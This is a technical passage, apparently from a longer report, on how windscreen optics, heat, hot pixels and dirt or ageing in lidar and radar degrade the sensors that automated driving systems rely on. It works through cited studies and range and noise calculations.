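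A Shack–Hartmann sensor measures W with a grid of tiny lenses that each focus part of the beam to a spot. A slope in the wavefront moves the spot sideways, and software calculates the Zernike coefficients from these shifts. In *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms*, Wolf, Ulrich and Braun (2023) consider the method too slow and expensive for checking every windscreen on a production line. A few smooth Zernike terms also cannot describe a pit a fraction of a millimetre wide, so a windscreen could have excellent low-order coefficients and still glare badly against the sun.

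### What refractive power misses

Windscreen makers check their glass mainly by its refractive power, which is the strength of a lens in dioptres (one divided by the focal length in metres). Braun, in *Windscreens*, explains that the standard for this test dates from 1995 and was meant to ensure that the glass did not disturb a human observer. In mathematical terms, refractive power is the curvature of the wavefront. In the horizontal and vertical directions, it is

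Dₓ = ∂²W/∂x² and Dᵧ = ∂²W/∂y²

Wolf and colleagues confirmed this relation with a reference lens of about 0.1 dioptres, whose strength they recovered from Shack–Hartmann measurements.

The industry specifies only these two directions. Take a windscreen with pure oblique astigmatism, for which W = c·xy. The second derivatives of xy with respect to x and y are both zero, so both readings are zero, as they would be for flat glass. But the refractive power is +c along one diagonal and −c along the other. The glass focuses light along one diagonal and spreads it along the other, which blurs the image, and the test cannot detect this. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which oblique astigmatism affected the classification of road signs.

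They conclude that refractive power fundamentally cannot capture some relevant aberrations. This claim is stronger than the mathematics supports for oblique astigmatism, which a third reading along a diagonal would reveal. A complete map of curvature in all directions would determine W apart from a constant and the tilt terms, which do not affect sharpness. Their objection to current practice still holds, because a manufacturer could not tell from even a complete map how much astigmatism a particular neural network can tolerate.

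### Glass and camera as one optical system

Some engineers therefore want to replace refractive power with the modulation transfer function (MTF). The MTF is the percentage of contrast that an image keeps for stripes of a given fineness, where 100% means no loss and 0% means uniform grey. The MTF50 values in the droplet tests come from this function.

For independent parts of an imaging chain, such as a lens and a chip, the transfer functions multiply. If the lens passes 80% of the contrast and the chip 90%, the system passes 72%. If the windscreen were another independent part, its factor could be at most 100%, so adding it could never make the picture sharper.

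Wolf and colleagues photographed a test pattern with and without a windscreen in front of a car camera. The windscreen blurred the picture in one direction and sharpened it in the other. The transfer value fell from 52% to 39% at the top and bottom edges of the pattern, but rose from 45% to 52% at the left edge and from 47% to 54% at the right edge.

The explanation lies in the focus. A lens focuses light onto a slightly curved surface, but the chip is flat, so at some places in the picture the focus lies a few micrometres in front of the chip or behind it. The windscreen shifts the focus as well, and the two offsets add:

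Δz = Δz(windscreen) + Δz(lens)

If a lens focuses 10 micrometres behind the chip at one corner of the picture, a windscreen that pulls the focus forward by 10 micrometres cancels the error. If another camera of the same model focuses 10 micrometres in front of the chip at that corner, the same windscreen doubles the error to 20 micrometres.

A limit on the windscreen's own transfer function would therefore reject some glass that works well with its camera and accept some that does not. Wolf and colleagues measured only one combination of camera and windscreen, but the increase they found is enough to show that the two transfer functions do not simply multiply. Measuring each camera together with its windscreen would avoid the problem, though the glass changes shape and tension again when it is fitted into the car body. The measurement is also difficult to reproduce between laboratories.

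When a repair shop replaces a windscreen, it pairs the camera with glass that nobody has measured together with that camera. The camera may have passed a factory test with its original windscreen, but its focus errors now add to those of the new one. The camera may also end up in a slightly different position. Recalibration can correct for this, but it does not sharpen a blurred picture.

Even a perfect measurement of the pair would not guarantee that a perception model performs well. The transfer function measures how much contrast survives but not how fine detail shifts sideways, so two different blurs can have the same transfer function. A developer would also need to know how much blur causes the model to start missing objects, which depends on its training. Wolf and colleagues say windscreens may well be good enough already, since no one knows what optical quality the algorithms need.

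*Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) describes blurring a network's input using random Zernike coefficients and comparing the network's results with optical measures. *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving* (2024) proposes a perception network that also estimates the combined aberrations of camera and windscreen, which a factory could use to test the assembled pair.

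### Up to ten percentage points from poor glass

Krebs, Müller and Braun (2021), in *Impact of Windshield Optical Aberrations on Visual Range Camera Based Classification Tasks*, linked optical measurements of glass to a neural network's errors. They measured the wavefronts behind two samples of laminated safety glass, one of high and one of low optical quality, and calculated point spread functions from the wavefronts' Zernike coefficients. A point spread function is the small patch of light that a single distant point produces in the picture, and it varies across the picture because the glass is uneven. To simulate a photograph through the sample, a computer replaces each point of a clear image with its patch and adds the patches together.

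They then trained a neural network on the unmodified images and tested it on the simulated ones. The high-quality glass had a negligible effect on overall accuracy, but the low-quality glass reduced it by up to ten percentage points.

Two samples cannot show how common poor glass is on the road, and the network was not trained on blurred images, which probably made it more sensitive to blur than a production model. Classifying an image is also a different task from finding a distant pedestrian in one. The experiment does show that differences between unworn panes can affect a network's performance. A similar simulation of worn glass would need to add the veil separately, because the bright lights that cause it may lie outside the picture.

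### Lane keeping with damaged and replaced glass

TÜV Rheinland's *Advanced driver assistance systems not always reliable in long-term operation* (2021) reports track tests of a lane-keeping assistant, which uses a camera to find the lane markings and steers the car back when it drifts. The German inspection company and the British Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) drove a modified car on straight and curved sections of the Zalazone test track in Hungary. They simulated stone damage in front of the camera, miscalibrated it as a careless repair shop might after replacing the windscreen, artificially aged some components, interrupted the car's data line and altered the chassis.

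Lane keeping got worse with the simulated stone damage and, in rare cases, switched off without warning. The car also crossed lane markings with no warning or steering correction. When the testers interrupted the data line during a drive, the system switched off at once and the steering wheel jerked back towards the centre, which could surprise a driver.

From this work, TÜV Rheinland and TRL projected that degraded lane-keeping systems would cause an average of about 790,000 "risk events" a year on EU roads in 2029, and as many as 2.3 million in another scenario. A risk event is any failure that reduces the system's performance, including when the system correctly switches itself off because damaged glass obscures its camera's view. The announcement does not estimate how many crashes would result. The projection is hard to check because the announcement omits the number of test runs and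 the size of the simulated damage, and it rests partly on tests with a single car. TÜV Rheinland also has a commercial interest in the regular inspections it recommends.

The study estimated that EU garages would replace 9.7 million camera-equipped windscreens in 2025, up from two million in 2019.

Insurance data are more reassuring. Autobody News' *Testing indicates ADAS may also drift or need calibration after normal use* quotes an industry white paper on findings by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurers' research body. Subarus and Hondas more than five years old still had lower crash claim rates with driver assistance than without it. But the claims cover all kinds of crash and weather, so the average could easily hide a weakness that appears only behind worn glass in a low sun.

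## Heat and ageing inside the camera

Behind the windscreen, heat and age also change the camera's own lens, housing and chip.

### Focus and focal length

Heat makes a lens expand, which flattens its curved surfaces. It also changes the refractive index n, which describes how strongly the material bends light. For a single thin lens, the two effects combine to

Δf/f = (α − β/(n − 1)) × ΔT

where f is the focal length, ΔT the rise in temperature, α the expansion per degree and β the change in refractive index per degree.

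In ordinary optical glass, both effects are small, and f changes by only a few millionths per degree. Acrylic expands about ten times as much, and its refractive index falls as it warms. Both effects lengthen f, together by roughly 0.03% per degree, so warming by 50 °C would make it about 1.5% too long. Designers who use plastic elements therefore combine them so that the changes nearly cancel.

The housing expands as well. Aluminium expands by about 23 millionths of its length per degree, so if an aluminium housing holding a glass lens with a focal length of 6 mm warms from 20 to 70 °C, the chip moves 7 micrometres away from the lens while the focus stays almost where it was. At an aperture of f/2 (an opening half as wide as the focal length), this spreads a point of light into a spot 3.5 micrometres wide, slightly more than one pixel on a chip with 3-micrometre pixels. This mild blur adds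 to any focus error from the factory or the windscreen.

The same movement enlarges the image. The focal length in a camera's intrinsic calibration is in effect the distance from lens to chip, measured in pixels. In this example it grows by about 0.1%, after allowing for the chip's own small expansion. A point at the image centre stays where it is, while a point 1,000 pixels away moves outwards by about 1 pixel (1,000 × 0.001).

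A one-pixel error makes no practical difference to a network that draws boxes around pedestrians, and it has little effect on estimates of direction. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the software would misplace a car near the edge of the picture and 50 metres ahead by 2.5 cm. If the camera were turned by one degree, the error would be almost 0.9 metres.

Measuring distance with two cameras is far more sensitive to heat. The distance is f × b/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the cameras and d is the difference in the object's position between the two pictures, in pixels. With b = 0.3 metres and f = 2,000 pixels, an object 50 metres away gives d = 12. If the sun warms only one camera, a point near the edge of its picture moves by one pixel. The software then measures d as 11 or 13 and computes a distance of 55 or 46 metres. For an object 100 metres away, the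 same one-pixel shift gives 120 or 86 metres. If both cameras warm equally, the error stays near 0.1%.

Uneven heating can also tilt parts. *RETINA* (2024) describes a laboratory facility for testing spacecraft cameras. Its builders calibrated it once, then tracked the calibration for 28 hours. The average error changed with the temperature, while the scatter around it stayed constant. The calibration shifted fastest when the temperature was changing fastest, which fits the builders' explanation that temperature differences within the facility bent and tilted its optics. A car camera may therefore drift most in the first minutes of a drive, although its small housing reaches an even temperature faster than a laboratory bench does.

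Small drifts are hard to measure on the road. *Auto-calibration Method Using Stop Signs for Urban Autonomous Driving Applications* (2020) reports four chessboard calibrations during one drive of about 12 km, in which the measured focal length rose from 1,810 to 1,935 pixels, a spread of 6.6%. In a 6 mm lens, a real change of that size would require the lens to move about 0.4 mm relative to the chip, enough to ruin the focus. Most of the spread therefore probably comes from errors in the calibration procedure, and errors that large would hide a thermal drift of 0.1%.

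### Dark current

Heat also frees electrons in the chip's silicon, and these add to a pixel's signal in the same way as electrons freed by light. The current they produce, called dark current, doubles about every 7 °C. Between 25 and 81 °C it doubles eight times, to about 256 times its initial strength.

Software can subtract the average dark current but not its random variation, which is about the square root of the number of electrons. Suppose a pixel collects 0.3 dark electrons per frame at 25 °C and 77 at 81 °C, and a dimly lit pedestrian adds 50 electrons. At 25 °C, the noise is about √50 ≈ 7 electrons, so the signal is seven times the noise. At 81 °C, the noise is about √127 ≈ 11 electrons, and the ratio falls to 4.4. In daylight, when the scene adds 5,000 electrons, the same heat barely changes the ratio.

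Parked cars get hottest during the brightest hours of the day, which limits the harm from heat. Heat is harder to deal with when a car enters a tunnel or underground garage right after hours in the sun, and on warm nights when the camera's own electronics keep it hot.

### Changes that remain after cooling

An engineer can separate lasting changes from reversible drift by returning the camera to its original test temperature and measuring it again. Any remaining difference in sharpness or focal length beyond the measurement error is permanent. Comparing frames from January and July mixes lasting changes with reversible drift.

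In many car cameras, adhesive holds the lens at the position that gave the sharpest picture in the factory. The lens barrel, adhesive and circuit board expand by different amounts, so each warm day strains the joint. Adhesive can also creep under load, absorb moisture and crack. If the lens settles 10 micrometres out of position, an f/2 camera spreads each point into a blur 5 micrometres wide at every temperature. If the lens settles at an angle, one side of the picture may stay sharp while the other blurs. Shahbeigi and colleagues also list electronic ageing and loosening from prolonged vibration among the changes in cameras over time.

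Some plastics and adhesives turn yellow under heat and sunlight and then absorb more blue light. If blue transmittance falls from 90% to 72%, the software can restore the colours by multiplying the blue values by 1.25, but this also increases the noise in those values by a quarter.

### A thermal cycling test without visible ageing

In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) describe a German project that combines sensors on cars with sensors at the roadside. They wanted a degradation monitor for the cameras, software that estimates a sensor's condition and triggers a response such as cleaning. To find out what it should detect, they first aged automotive cameras by repeatedly heating and cooling them under LV124, German carmakers' test standard for electronic components.

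These initial tests showed no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration, so the team built a monitor for conditions that immediately degrade the image, such as dirt, ice, fogging, bad weather and permanent image sensor defects.

That was a sensible priority, because the result suggests that at least some production cameras survive this kind of stress without large changes, but it does not establish how cameras in general age. Wan and colleagues do not report how many cameras they tested, how many cycles each went through or the smallest change they could have measured. If they tested five cameras and none degraded, for example, up to 45% of such cameras could still be prone to degradation (at 95% confidence). They also cite earlier studies in which automotive cameras lost sharpness or calibration.

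Converting test cycles into years is also uncertain. A common rule from metal fatigue assumes that damage per cycle grows with the temperature range raised to some power. If a test cycle spans 125 °C and a normal day spans 40 °C, a power of 2.5 makes one test cycle equal to about 17 days, so 275 cycles represent 13 years. With a power of 1.5, representing 13 years would take about 860 cycles. The right power depends on how the particular adhesive fails. Tests that only heat and cool the camera also omit sunlight, which yellows plastic, and road vibration.

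The monitor is a neural network that assigns raw camera images to fault classes. Wan and colleagues trained candidate networks on recordings from the ageing tests, public driving data and faults they had created physically. The most accurate candidate reached 97.2%. They chose one with 96.7% accuracy because it performed better on datasets not used in training, so the "over 97%" in their summary does not describe the chosen network.

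They also drove with clear, broken and partly covered lenses and ran a YOLO detector on the frames. Its mAP, the detection score used in the mud tests, was 0.65 with the clear lens, 0.54 with the broken one and 0.28 with a leaf over part of the lens. The exact values are unreliable because each condition had only 50 to 60 samples, but the leaf clearly lowered the score more than the broken lens did. They did not test a lens that had slowly lost focus. A network that classifies single pictures would probably miss a 0.1% change in focal length, since the picture would still look normal.

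### How hot pixels accumulate

A hot pixel is one with a permanently high dark current, which appears as a bright dot in the same place in every frame. In complete darkness, its value is

value = R × T + b

where T is the exposure time, R the rate at which dark current builds up and b an offset that is present even in the shortest exposure.

Glenn Chapman's group at Simon Fraser University in Canada has tracked hot pixels in more than 30 consumer cameras over about 15 years. The researchers take images in the dark at several exposure times and fit a straight line to each suspect pixel's values against exposure time. They count the pixel as hot only if the slope clearly exceeds its error.

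Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2013), in *Empirical formula for rates of hot pixel defects*, found that the growth rate depends on the size of the pixels and on the ISO setting, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Hot Pixel Characteristics for 7 to 1.3 micron Pixels*, extended the measurements to phone cameras. Meneses (2021), in *What Creates Noticeable Defects on Digital Imagers?*, a thesis from the same group, gives an updated formula for CMOS chips, the type in nearly all current cameras:

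D = 10^(−1.12) × S^(−3.15) × ISO^(0.522)

D is the number of new hot pixels per square millimetre per year, and S is the pixel width in micrometres. Halving the pixel width multiplies D by about nine. Raising the ISO setting from 800 to 6400, as a camera might at night, triples D because weaker defects become visible.

A chip with 2 million pixels, each 3 micrometres wide, has an area of 18 mm². At ISO 800, the formula gives 0.08 new hot pixels per mm² per year, or about 14 across the whole chip after ten years. A chip with 8 million pixels, each 2.1 micrometres wide, would gain about 85 in the same time.

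These numbers apply only roughly to car cameras. The group used exposures of up to 2 seconds, while a car camera may expose a frame for 20 milliseconds, which gives a hot pixel a hundredth of the time to brighten. But if the pixel's dark current also doubles every 7 °C, it will brighten about as much in that shorter time on a chip 46 °C hotter.

### Cosmic rays and flight altitude

Most of the damage starts with high-energy particles from space, which strike the upper atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons. A neutron that hits the chip can knock a silicon atom out of its place in the crystal, leaving a defect that releases electrons more easily than intact silicon does.

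Theuwissen (2005), in *Influence of Terrestrial Cosmic Rays on the Reliability of CCD Image Sensors*, tested this explanation with CCDs, an older type of image chip. He stored them on a shelf near sea level in Belgium, measured them every few weeks or months over four years, and sent some of them elsewhere:

| Where the chips went | New hot pixels compared with the shelf in Belgium |
|---|---|
| Jungfraujoch, Switzerland, 3,450 metres up, for 3 months | About 10 times as many strong ones, 5 times as many weak ones |
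| Tokyo and back by air, about 24 hours of flight | As many as in 100 days on the shelf |
| Tokyo and back by boat, 80 days | About the same, with slightly fewer strong ones |
| A laboratory 250 metres underground, for 3 months | 10 to 1,000 times fewer strong ones, almost as many weak ones |

The calculated number of neutrons rises by similar factors, about 9 on the mountain and 118 in the aircraft. The underground result suggests that weak hot pixels have a second cause, which Theuwissen suspects is a slow general rise in dark current. Swanson and Filo, at Kodak, exposed chips to neutron beams and also concluded that cosmic rays are the main cause of new bright pixels. They add that alpha particles from a chip's cover glass can permanently damage the chip.

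The image sensors Theuwissen tested developed hot pixels even while switched off. A car that is usually parked therefore collects hot pixels about as fast as a taxi of the same age, although its windscreen wears much more slowly than the taxi's.

The Tokyo flights imply that an hour at 33,000 feet (10 km) does about as much damage as 100 hours on the ground. A camera on an airliner that spends ten hours a day at that altitude would age about 42 times as fast as one in a car. After ten years, the 2-megapixel chip would have about 600 hot pixels and the 8-megapixel chip about 3,600. This estimate combines measurements on different kinds of chip, although Theuwissen argues that the damage occurs in any silicon sensor. Low-flying drones get little extra exposure.

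### From one pixel to a visible patch

Camera makers list defective pixels at the factory, and the camera can replace each one's value with an average of its neighbours. Pixels that become hot later are not on the list, so their errors reach the perception model unless the camera also checks for new defects in service.

Colour processing spreads a hot pixel's false value to its neighbours, because each pixel normally sits behind a red, green or blue filter and software estimates the two missing colours from the surrounding pixels. JPEG compression spreads the error further. According to Chapman, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Image degradation from hot pixel defects with pixel size shrinkage*, two hot pixels within a 5 × 5 pixel square can spoil a 16 × 16 pixel area. A 20-megapixel camera with 128 hot pixels has a 4% chance of containing such a pair. They expected a chip with 4-micrometre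 pixels to reach 128 hot pixels in 3.2 years at ISO 3200 and 1.4 years at ISO 6400. The formula in Meneses's thesis gives about 5.5 and 3.8 years, so forecasts of this kind can be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Meneses warns that a few defects could mislead the neural networks in self-driving cars. But the experiments he cites used noise and stickers designed to fool a network, and random hot pixels are much less likely to form such a pattern.

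### Debris on the image chip

*Impact of Blemish Artefacts on Object Detection Models in Autonomous Driving* (Augustine, Schwab and colleagues, 2024) is a study of blemishes, the small dark spots that appear when particles trapped on the image chip during manufacture cast shadows. The researchers, some of whom worked for the car-parts supplier Valeo, wanted to know how large a blemish has to be before the factory should scrap the camera. A flake that comes loose inside an older camera could cast the same kind of shadow.

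They modelled the share of light lost at a distance r from the centre of the blemish as

loss = Q × exp(−(r²/2σ²)^P)

Q is the loss at the darkest point, σ sets the width, and a larger P gives a flatter middle and a sharper edge. The model's brightness values agreed with those of a real blemish, though the paper shows this comparison for only one example.

To obtain a worst case, the researchers then trained a YOLOv5 detector only on clean road images and tested it on images with added blemishes. Even on clean images, the detector missed 31% of the cars.

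In one test with a blemish on every object, blemishes up to 10 pixels wide had no noticeable effect. The largest and darkest, 50 pixels wide with 90% of the light lost, raised the share of missed objects by 12.8 percentage points. Nearly all of this increase came from smaller objects. Among the largest quarter, the share rose by no more than one point. The reported critical width was 20 pixels for most object sizes. A spot that wide covers 314 pixels, so it can completely hide an object in the smallest quarter, all of which covered 304 pixels or fewer.

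In a second test, randomly placed dark blemishes covered 1% of the picture, and the detector missed at most about one more object in a hundred.

By this measure, a single hot pixel is probably harmless even after colour processing, but the 16-pixel patch from two hot pixels close together comes near the critical width. The comparison is rough because hot pixels are bright and blemishes are dark.

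The random test also averages over many positions, whereas a real blemish stays in one place for the life of the camera. A blemish in most parts of the image would hardly matter, but one where distant pedestrians usually appear could hide a pedestrian in frame after frame, as a patch of mud can.

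## Lidar and radar: signal lost through covers and ageing parts

Lidar and radar signals cross the sensor's cover twice, whereas a camera only receives light. A film of dirt that blocks 20% of the outgoing signal also blocks 20% of the returning echo. The resulting loss of range depends on how quickly the echo weakens with distance.

### From transmittance to range

If a cover has transmittance T in each direction, the received power is proportional to T², because the outgoing signal and the returning echo both pass through it.

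A lidar beam is narrow. If it is 0.1 degrees wide, it is about 17 cm across at 100 metres and falls entirely on a car. All the light that leaves the sensor hits the car at any distance up to that and well beyond. The car's surface scatters the light in many directions, and the share that enters the sensor's lens falls with the square of the distance R:

P = k × T²/R²

Here P is the received power, and k combines the laser's power, the reflectivity of the car and the area of the lens. The sensor registers an echo only if P is above some minimum, Pmin. Setting P equal to Pmin and solving for R gives the maximum range:

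Rmax = T × √(k/Pmin)

A radar beam is often tens of degrees wide, so most of its power misses the car. The share that hits the car falls as 1/R², and the echo weakens by another factor of 1/R² on its way back:

P = k × T²/R⁴, so Rmax = √T × (k/Pmin)^(1/4)

If dirt reduces T from 0.90 to 0.70, both sensors receive 40% less power. The lidar's range falls by 22%, to 0.70/0.90 = 0.78 of its earlier value. The radar's range falls by 12%, to √0.78 = 0.88. If both sensors could previously detect a car at up to 200 metres, the lidar now detects it at up to 156 metres and the radar at up to 176.

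Maximum range also depends on the object's reflectivity. A lidar that can detect a white surface with 80% reflectivity up to 200 metres away can detect a black one with 10% reflectivity up to 71 metres away, and the same dirt cuts the black surface's range to 55 metres. Nearby objects return far more light than the sensor needs, so a car in slow traffic may show no symptoms.

### Where the formulas fail

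The derivation assumes that the signal passes through equally dirty parts of the cover in both directions. Some lidars send and receive through separate areas. Their range is proportional to the square root of the product of the two transmittances, so the same dirt in front of the laser alone reduces range by 12%.

It also assumes that the whole lidar beam hits the object. A thin post intercepts only part of a wide beam, so its echo falls as 1/R³ and the range loss is 15%. A radar can lose more range than assumed when it faces a large flat wall. The wall reflects the beam like a mirror, so the echo falls roughly as 1/R² and the range loss is 22%.

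Sunlight changes the result because it adds noise to a lidar's detector. A dirty cover weakens this sunlight too, but only once, because the sunlight passes through it only on the way in. If sunlight causes most of the noise and the sensor lowers its threshold to match the reduced noise, the range is proportional to T^0.75 and falls by 17%.

*Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems* (Rasshofer, Spies and Spies, 2011) examines how weather affects lidar signals. Fog absorbs and scatters a share of the light on every metre of the path. If fog with a visibility of about 300 metres limits a clean lidar to 100 metres, the dirty cover reduces that range to about 88 metres. This is a loss of 12%, compared with 22% in clear air, because a closer target also has less fog in front of it. The range is still shorter than with either the fog or the dirt alone.

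Scattering by dirt can make the loss much larger than the value calculated from the formula. Light that a dusty cover deflects by one degree lands 1.7 metres off target at 100 metres. A laboratory instrument with a wide detector would still count this light as transmitted. The T in the formula must include only light that stays in the beam, so a transmittance from a data sheet may be too high.

### Dew, dirt and foam on lidar covers

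*Contaminations on Lidar Sensor Covers* (2022) describes experiments in Graz, Austria, in which researchers put dew, dirt, artificial dirt, foam, water and oil on the covers of a single-beam lidar, the Riegl LD05-A20, and a spinning lidar for vehicles, the Ouster OS1-64. Dew, foam and artificial dirt over the whole transmitter completely blinded the Riegl. Dew almost completely blinded the Ouster.

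Dew shortens a lidar's range because it consists of tiny droplets, and each one acts as a strong lens that spreads light over tens of degrees. Only light that passes between the droplets stays in the beam. If droplets cover 80% of the window, T and the range both fall to about a fifth of their clean values. A smooth film of the same clean water would let nearly all the light of most lidars through.

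Dew, foam and artificial dirt also caused unwanted reflections at the Riegl's cover. A cover 2 cm in front of the laser sends back an echo after 0.13 nanoseconds. A typical laser pulse lasts several nanoseconds, so this echo overlaps with those from objects in the first few decimetres. A strong echo from the cover can also briefly overload the detector. If the software keeps only the first echo in each direction, it may record the cover and discard a car behind it.

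The researchers assessed the point clouds by counting the reflections from a target within a set time. According to Driving Vision News, a trade publication, the clean reference gave 110 points, and the team measured each contaminant five times. They had not yet studied how the target's distance and material affect the result.

That dependence matters because a count at one distance does not measure how much range a sensor has lost. If a clean lidar can detect a target at up to 100 metres and the test places it at 10 metres, the received power is 100 times the minimum needed. T could fall to a tenth of its clean value, cutting the range to 10 metres, before the number of points dropped. A contaminant that leaves the count at 110 could therefore be dangerous on a motorway. The complete blindness from dew is more informative because it occurred despite any such spare power.

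Virtual Vehicle Research's *Contaminations on Lidar Sensor Covers* (2022) is an open dataset containing point clouds from the Ouster lidar, the main echo peaks from the Riegl lidar and photographs of the contaminated covers.

Results for dirt on one car's lidar cover may not apply to another car's, even with the same weather and mileage. Vargas Rivero's doctoral thesis, *Simulation of LIDAR sensors in real environmental conditions* (2024), rules out a general description of dirt on lidar covers because the substances that stick and the pattern they form depend on the cover's shape and material. It instead sets out a method for collecting real samples and measuring their optical properties. A manufacturer that changes the cover's angle or coating would have to collect new samples.

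### How the parts of a lidar age

*Failure Mode Investigation to Enable LiDAR Health Monitoring for Automotive Application* (Chang, Jafarzadeh and colleagues, 2023), a review by General Motors engineers, goes through the lidar part by part. It classes a dirty window or loose bracket as an external fault because a dealer's technician can fix it without opening the sensor. For an internal fault, the technician has to replace the whole unit. The table summarises the slow internal changes the review describes.

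| Part | Slow change | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Turns less of its electrical power into light | Shorter range |
| Detector | Becomes less sensitive and noisier | Shorter range, false points |
| Timing and processing chips | Ageing transistors put the chips out of step | Dropped frames |
| Scanning mechanism | Friction increases | Fewer frames per second, narrower view, lower resolution |
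| Lenses and mirrors | Vibration moves them out of line | Missing parts of the view, missed objects |
| Heat sinks | Thermal contact loosens or thermal paste degrades | Shorter range, false points, shutdowns |
| Gaskets | Leak after repeated heating and cooling | Dust scatters light, moisture corrodes metal |

The review concludes that spinning lidars have more ways to fail than flash lidars, which light up the whole scene at once and have no moving parts. It also states that lidars fail more often than cameras and radars, but it is qualitative and contains no measured failure rates. An engineer can use it to decide what to monitor, but not to predict how many sensors will fail by year ten.

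The range formula helps rank some of these faults. Light leaves the laser only once, so range is proportional to the square root of the laser's power. A 20% loss of laser power therefore reduces the range by 11%, whereas a 20% drop in the cover's transmittance reduces it by 20%. The losses multiply, so the dirty cover from the first example and this weaker laser together reduce the range from 200 to 139 metres.

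Increased detector noise can do more harm than lost sensitivity. Suppose the sensor registers an echo when the signal exceeds five times the standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation grows by 25% and the threshold stays fixed, the threshold is only four times the new standard deviation. For normally distributed noise, false points become about 110 times more likely. Raising the threshold by 25% prevents this but shortens the range by 11%.

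#### Lasers under heat

Lee and Lee (2023), in *A study on self-diagnosis/prediction technology for LIDAR sensor of autonomous vehicles*, heated a lidar in a chamber at 80 °C, with the small thermoelectric cooler inside the sensor set to 16, 25 or 35 °C. The laser diode was the first part to go into thermal runaway. As a laser heats up, it turns less of its current into light and more into heat, which makes it hotter still. The runaway started when the voltage across the cooler reached about 2.5 volts, then accelerated rapidly.

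The experiment identifies a weak point, but it does not measure how much power a laser loses over years of normal use. It also shows how gradual ageing can cause a sudden failure. As a lidar's thermal paste degrades, the cooler has to work harder each summer, but the laser may work normally until the cooler reaches its limit.

Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025), a trade publication, gives the most optimistic figure. It reports that arrays of one type of chip laser survived 6,000 hours of operation at high temperature, which it equates to more than 300 years of use in the field. For a car driven 400 hours a year, 300 years is 120,000 hours, so each test hour would have to equal 20 hours on the road.

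Such factors usually come from the Arrhenius rule, which relates ageing to temperature through an activation energy. Raising the temperature from 60 to 107 °C speeds up ageing by a factor of 20 if the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, but by only 5.6 if it is 0.4. At the lower factor, the same test represents 84 years for the private car, but less than eight years for a taxi on the road twelve hours a day. Arrays that survive the test may still have lost power, and their survival does not show how well the cooler, the adhesives or the lenses around them would last.

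#### Dead pixels and worn scanners

One dead pixel matters far more in a lidar than in a camera because a lidar has far fewer pixels. The short-range flash lidar in the Ingolstadt experiments described below has 128 × 32 pixels for a field of view of 120 × 27.5 degrees. At its maximum range of 25 metres, each pixel covers an area about 41 cm wide and 37 cm high. A pedestrian at that distance fills only five or six pixels, so one dead pixel can remove almost a fifth of the points on that person.

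In a spinning lidar, each pair of laser and detector, called a channel, scans one horizontal line around the car. With 64 channels spread over 45 degrees, the lines are about 60 cm apart at 50 metres, so about three of them hit a pedestrian. If one channel fails, each pedestrian it would have hit at that distance loses about a third of their points in every frame.

A worn scanner affects measurements of moving objects most. If friction slows the scan from 10 to 8 frames per second, a car approaching at 20 metres per second moves 2.5 metres between frames instead of 2. According to Chang and colleagues, a slower scan can also put the lidar out of step with the other sensors. If software then combines a lidar frame with a camera picture taken 50 milliseconds later, the car is a metre closer in the picture.

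#### Drift in distance and internal calibration

Lidar measurements also shift with temperature. In *Characterization of a RS-LiDAR for 3D Perception* (2017), researchers placed a spinning lidar 1.45 metres from a white wall and recorded the distance as the sensor warmed up from 27 °C. The measurements drifted, but their noise remained stable. The researchers suspected that the heat deformed a mirror. Averaging many measurements does not remove such an error because it affects them all in the same way.

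Heat also affects the optics. Kettelgerdes and Böhm measured the intrinsic calibration and sharpness of a time-of-flight camera, which is closely related to flash lidar, at different temperatures. They could partly predict the loss of sharpness from changes in calibration. Regular recalibration might therefore be a way to detect a lens that has moved, as well as to correct for it. However, both experiments concern reversible thermal drift, not ageing.

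### The Ingolstadt ageing bench

Researchers in Ingolstadt, Germany, built a test bench that ages three Continental flash lidars side by side and measures lasting changes in them during the process. *Accelerated Real-Life (ARL) Testing and Characterization of Automotive LiDAR Sensors* (Kettelgerdes, Hillmann and colleagues, 2023) describes the bench and explains that public data on lidar ageing are scarce because manufacturers regard such data as sensitive, the sensors are expensive to wear out, and researchers have not agreed on an ageing procedure.

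The three lidars run while a cooling plate takes them from −10 to 85 °C. One full cycle lasts six hours. At every 5 °C step, once the housings have settled at the set temperature, the bench turns the lidars past a row of targets in steps of 0.9 degrees, the width of one pixel. At each angle it records ten frames and the temperatures, voltages and currents of the main components.

The central target, 1.1 metres away, has three stripes that reflect 18%, 50% and 80% of the light. Comparing the intensity from these stripes over many cycles should show where the laser beam is getting weaker. Calibration patterns on either side reveal changes in the lens. The team also planned to track the number of dead pixels, the noise in each pixel and the accuracy of the measured distances.

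Kettelgerdes and colleagues gave the temperatures, cycle time and target distances of their set-up, but the only results they published were sample frames, which do not show how the sensor aged. In these frames, the accuracy of the measured distance depended strongly on the intensity of the echo, because the sensor locates a weak pulse less reliably. An aged laser might therefore make distances less accurate well before the sensor stops detecting objects.

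The loss of laser power, the drift in calibration and the growth in dead pixels over the sensor's life had not yet been measured, or compared with internal currents and voltages. The *Project description* from THI, the university that built the bench, lists life-cycle tests and prediction of remaining life as aims of a project that ran from October 2019 to September 2022.

The group's publication list, THI's *Journal Papers*, runs to 2024 and includes an April 2024 follow-up paper on the bench and condition monitoring, but no results from lidar ageing tests appear in its titles. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a review with software for simulating faults, cites work by Kettelgerdes and others on how temperature causes calibration drift in lidars. Temperature drift need not be permanent, so there still seems to be no public record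 of how a car lidar's laser power falls with age.

The bench could produce such a record within months. Under the metal-fatigue rule used earlier for cameras, with an exponent of 2.5, one 95 °C cycle does as much damage as about nine days with a daily range of 40 °C. Reproducing thirteen years of this damage would then take about 550 cycles, or 137 days. With an exponent of 1.5, it would take about 324 days.

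The record would be harder to interpret. A weaker laser and a less sensitive detector both lower the intensity, so it may not be possible to tell from the frames alone which one has aged. With only three sensors, up to 63% of such lidars could still be prone to degradation (at 95% confidence) even if none of the three degraded. Like the thermal tests on cameras, the cycles leave out sunlight and road vibration.

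### Why a bumper has to have the right thickness

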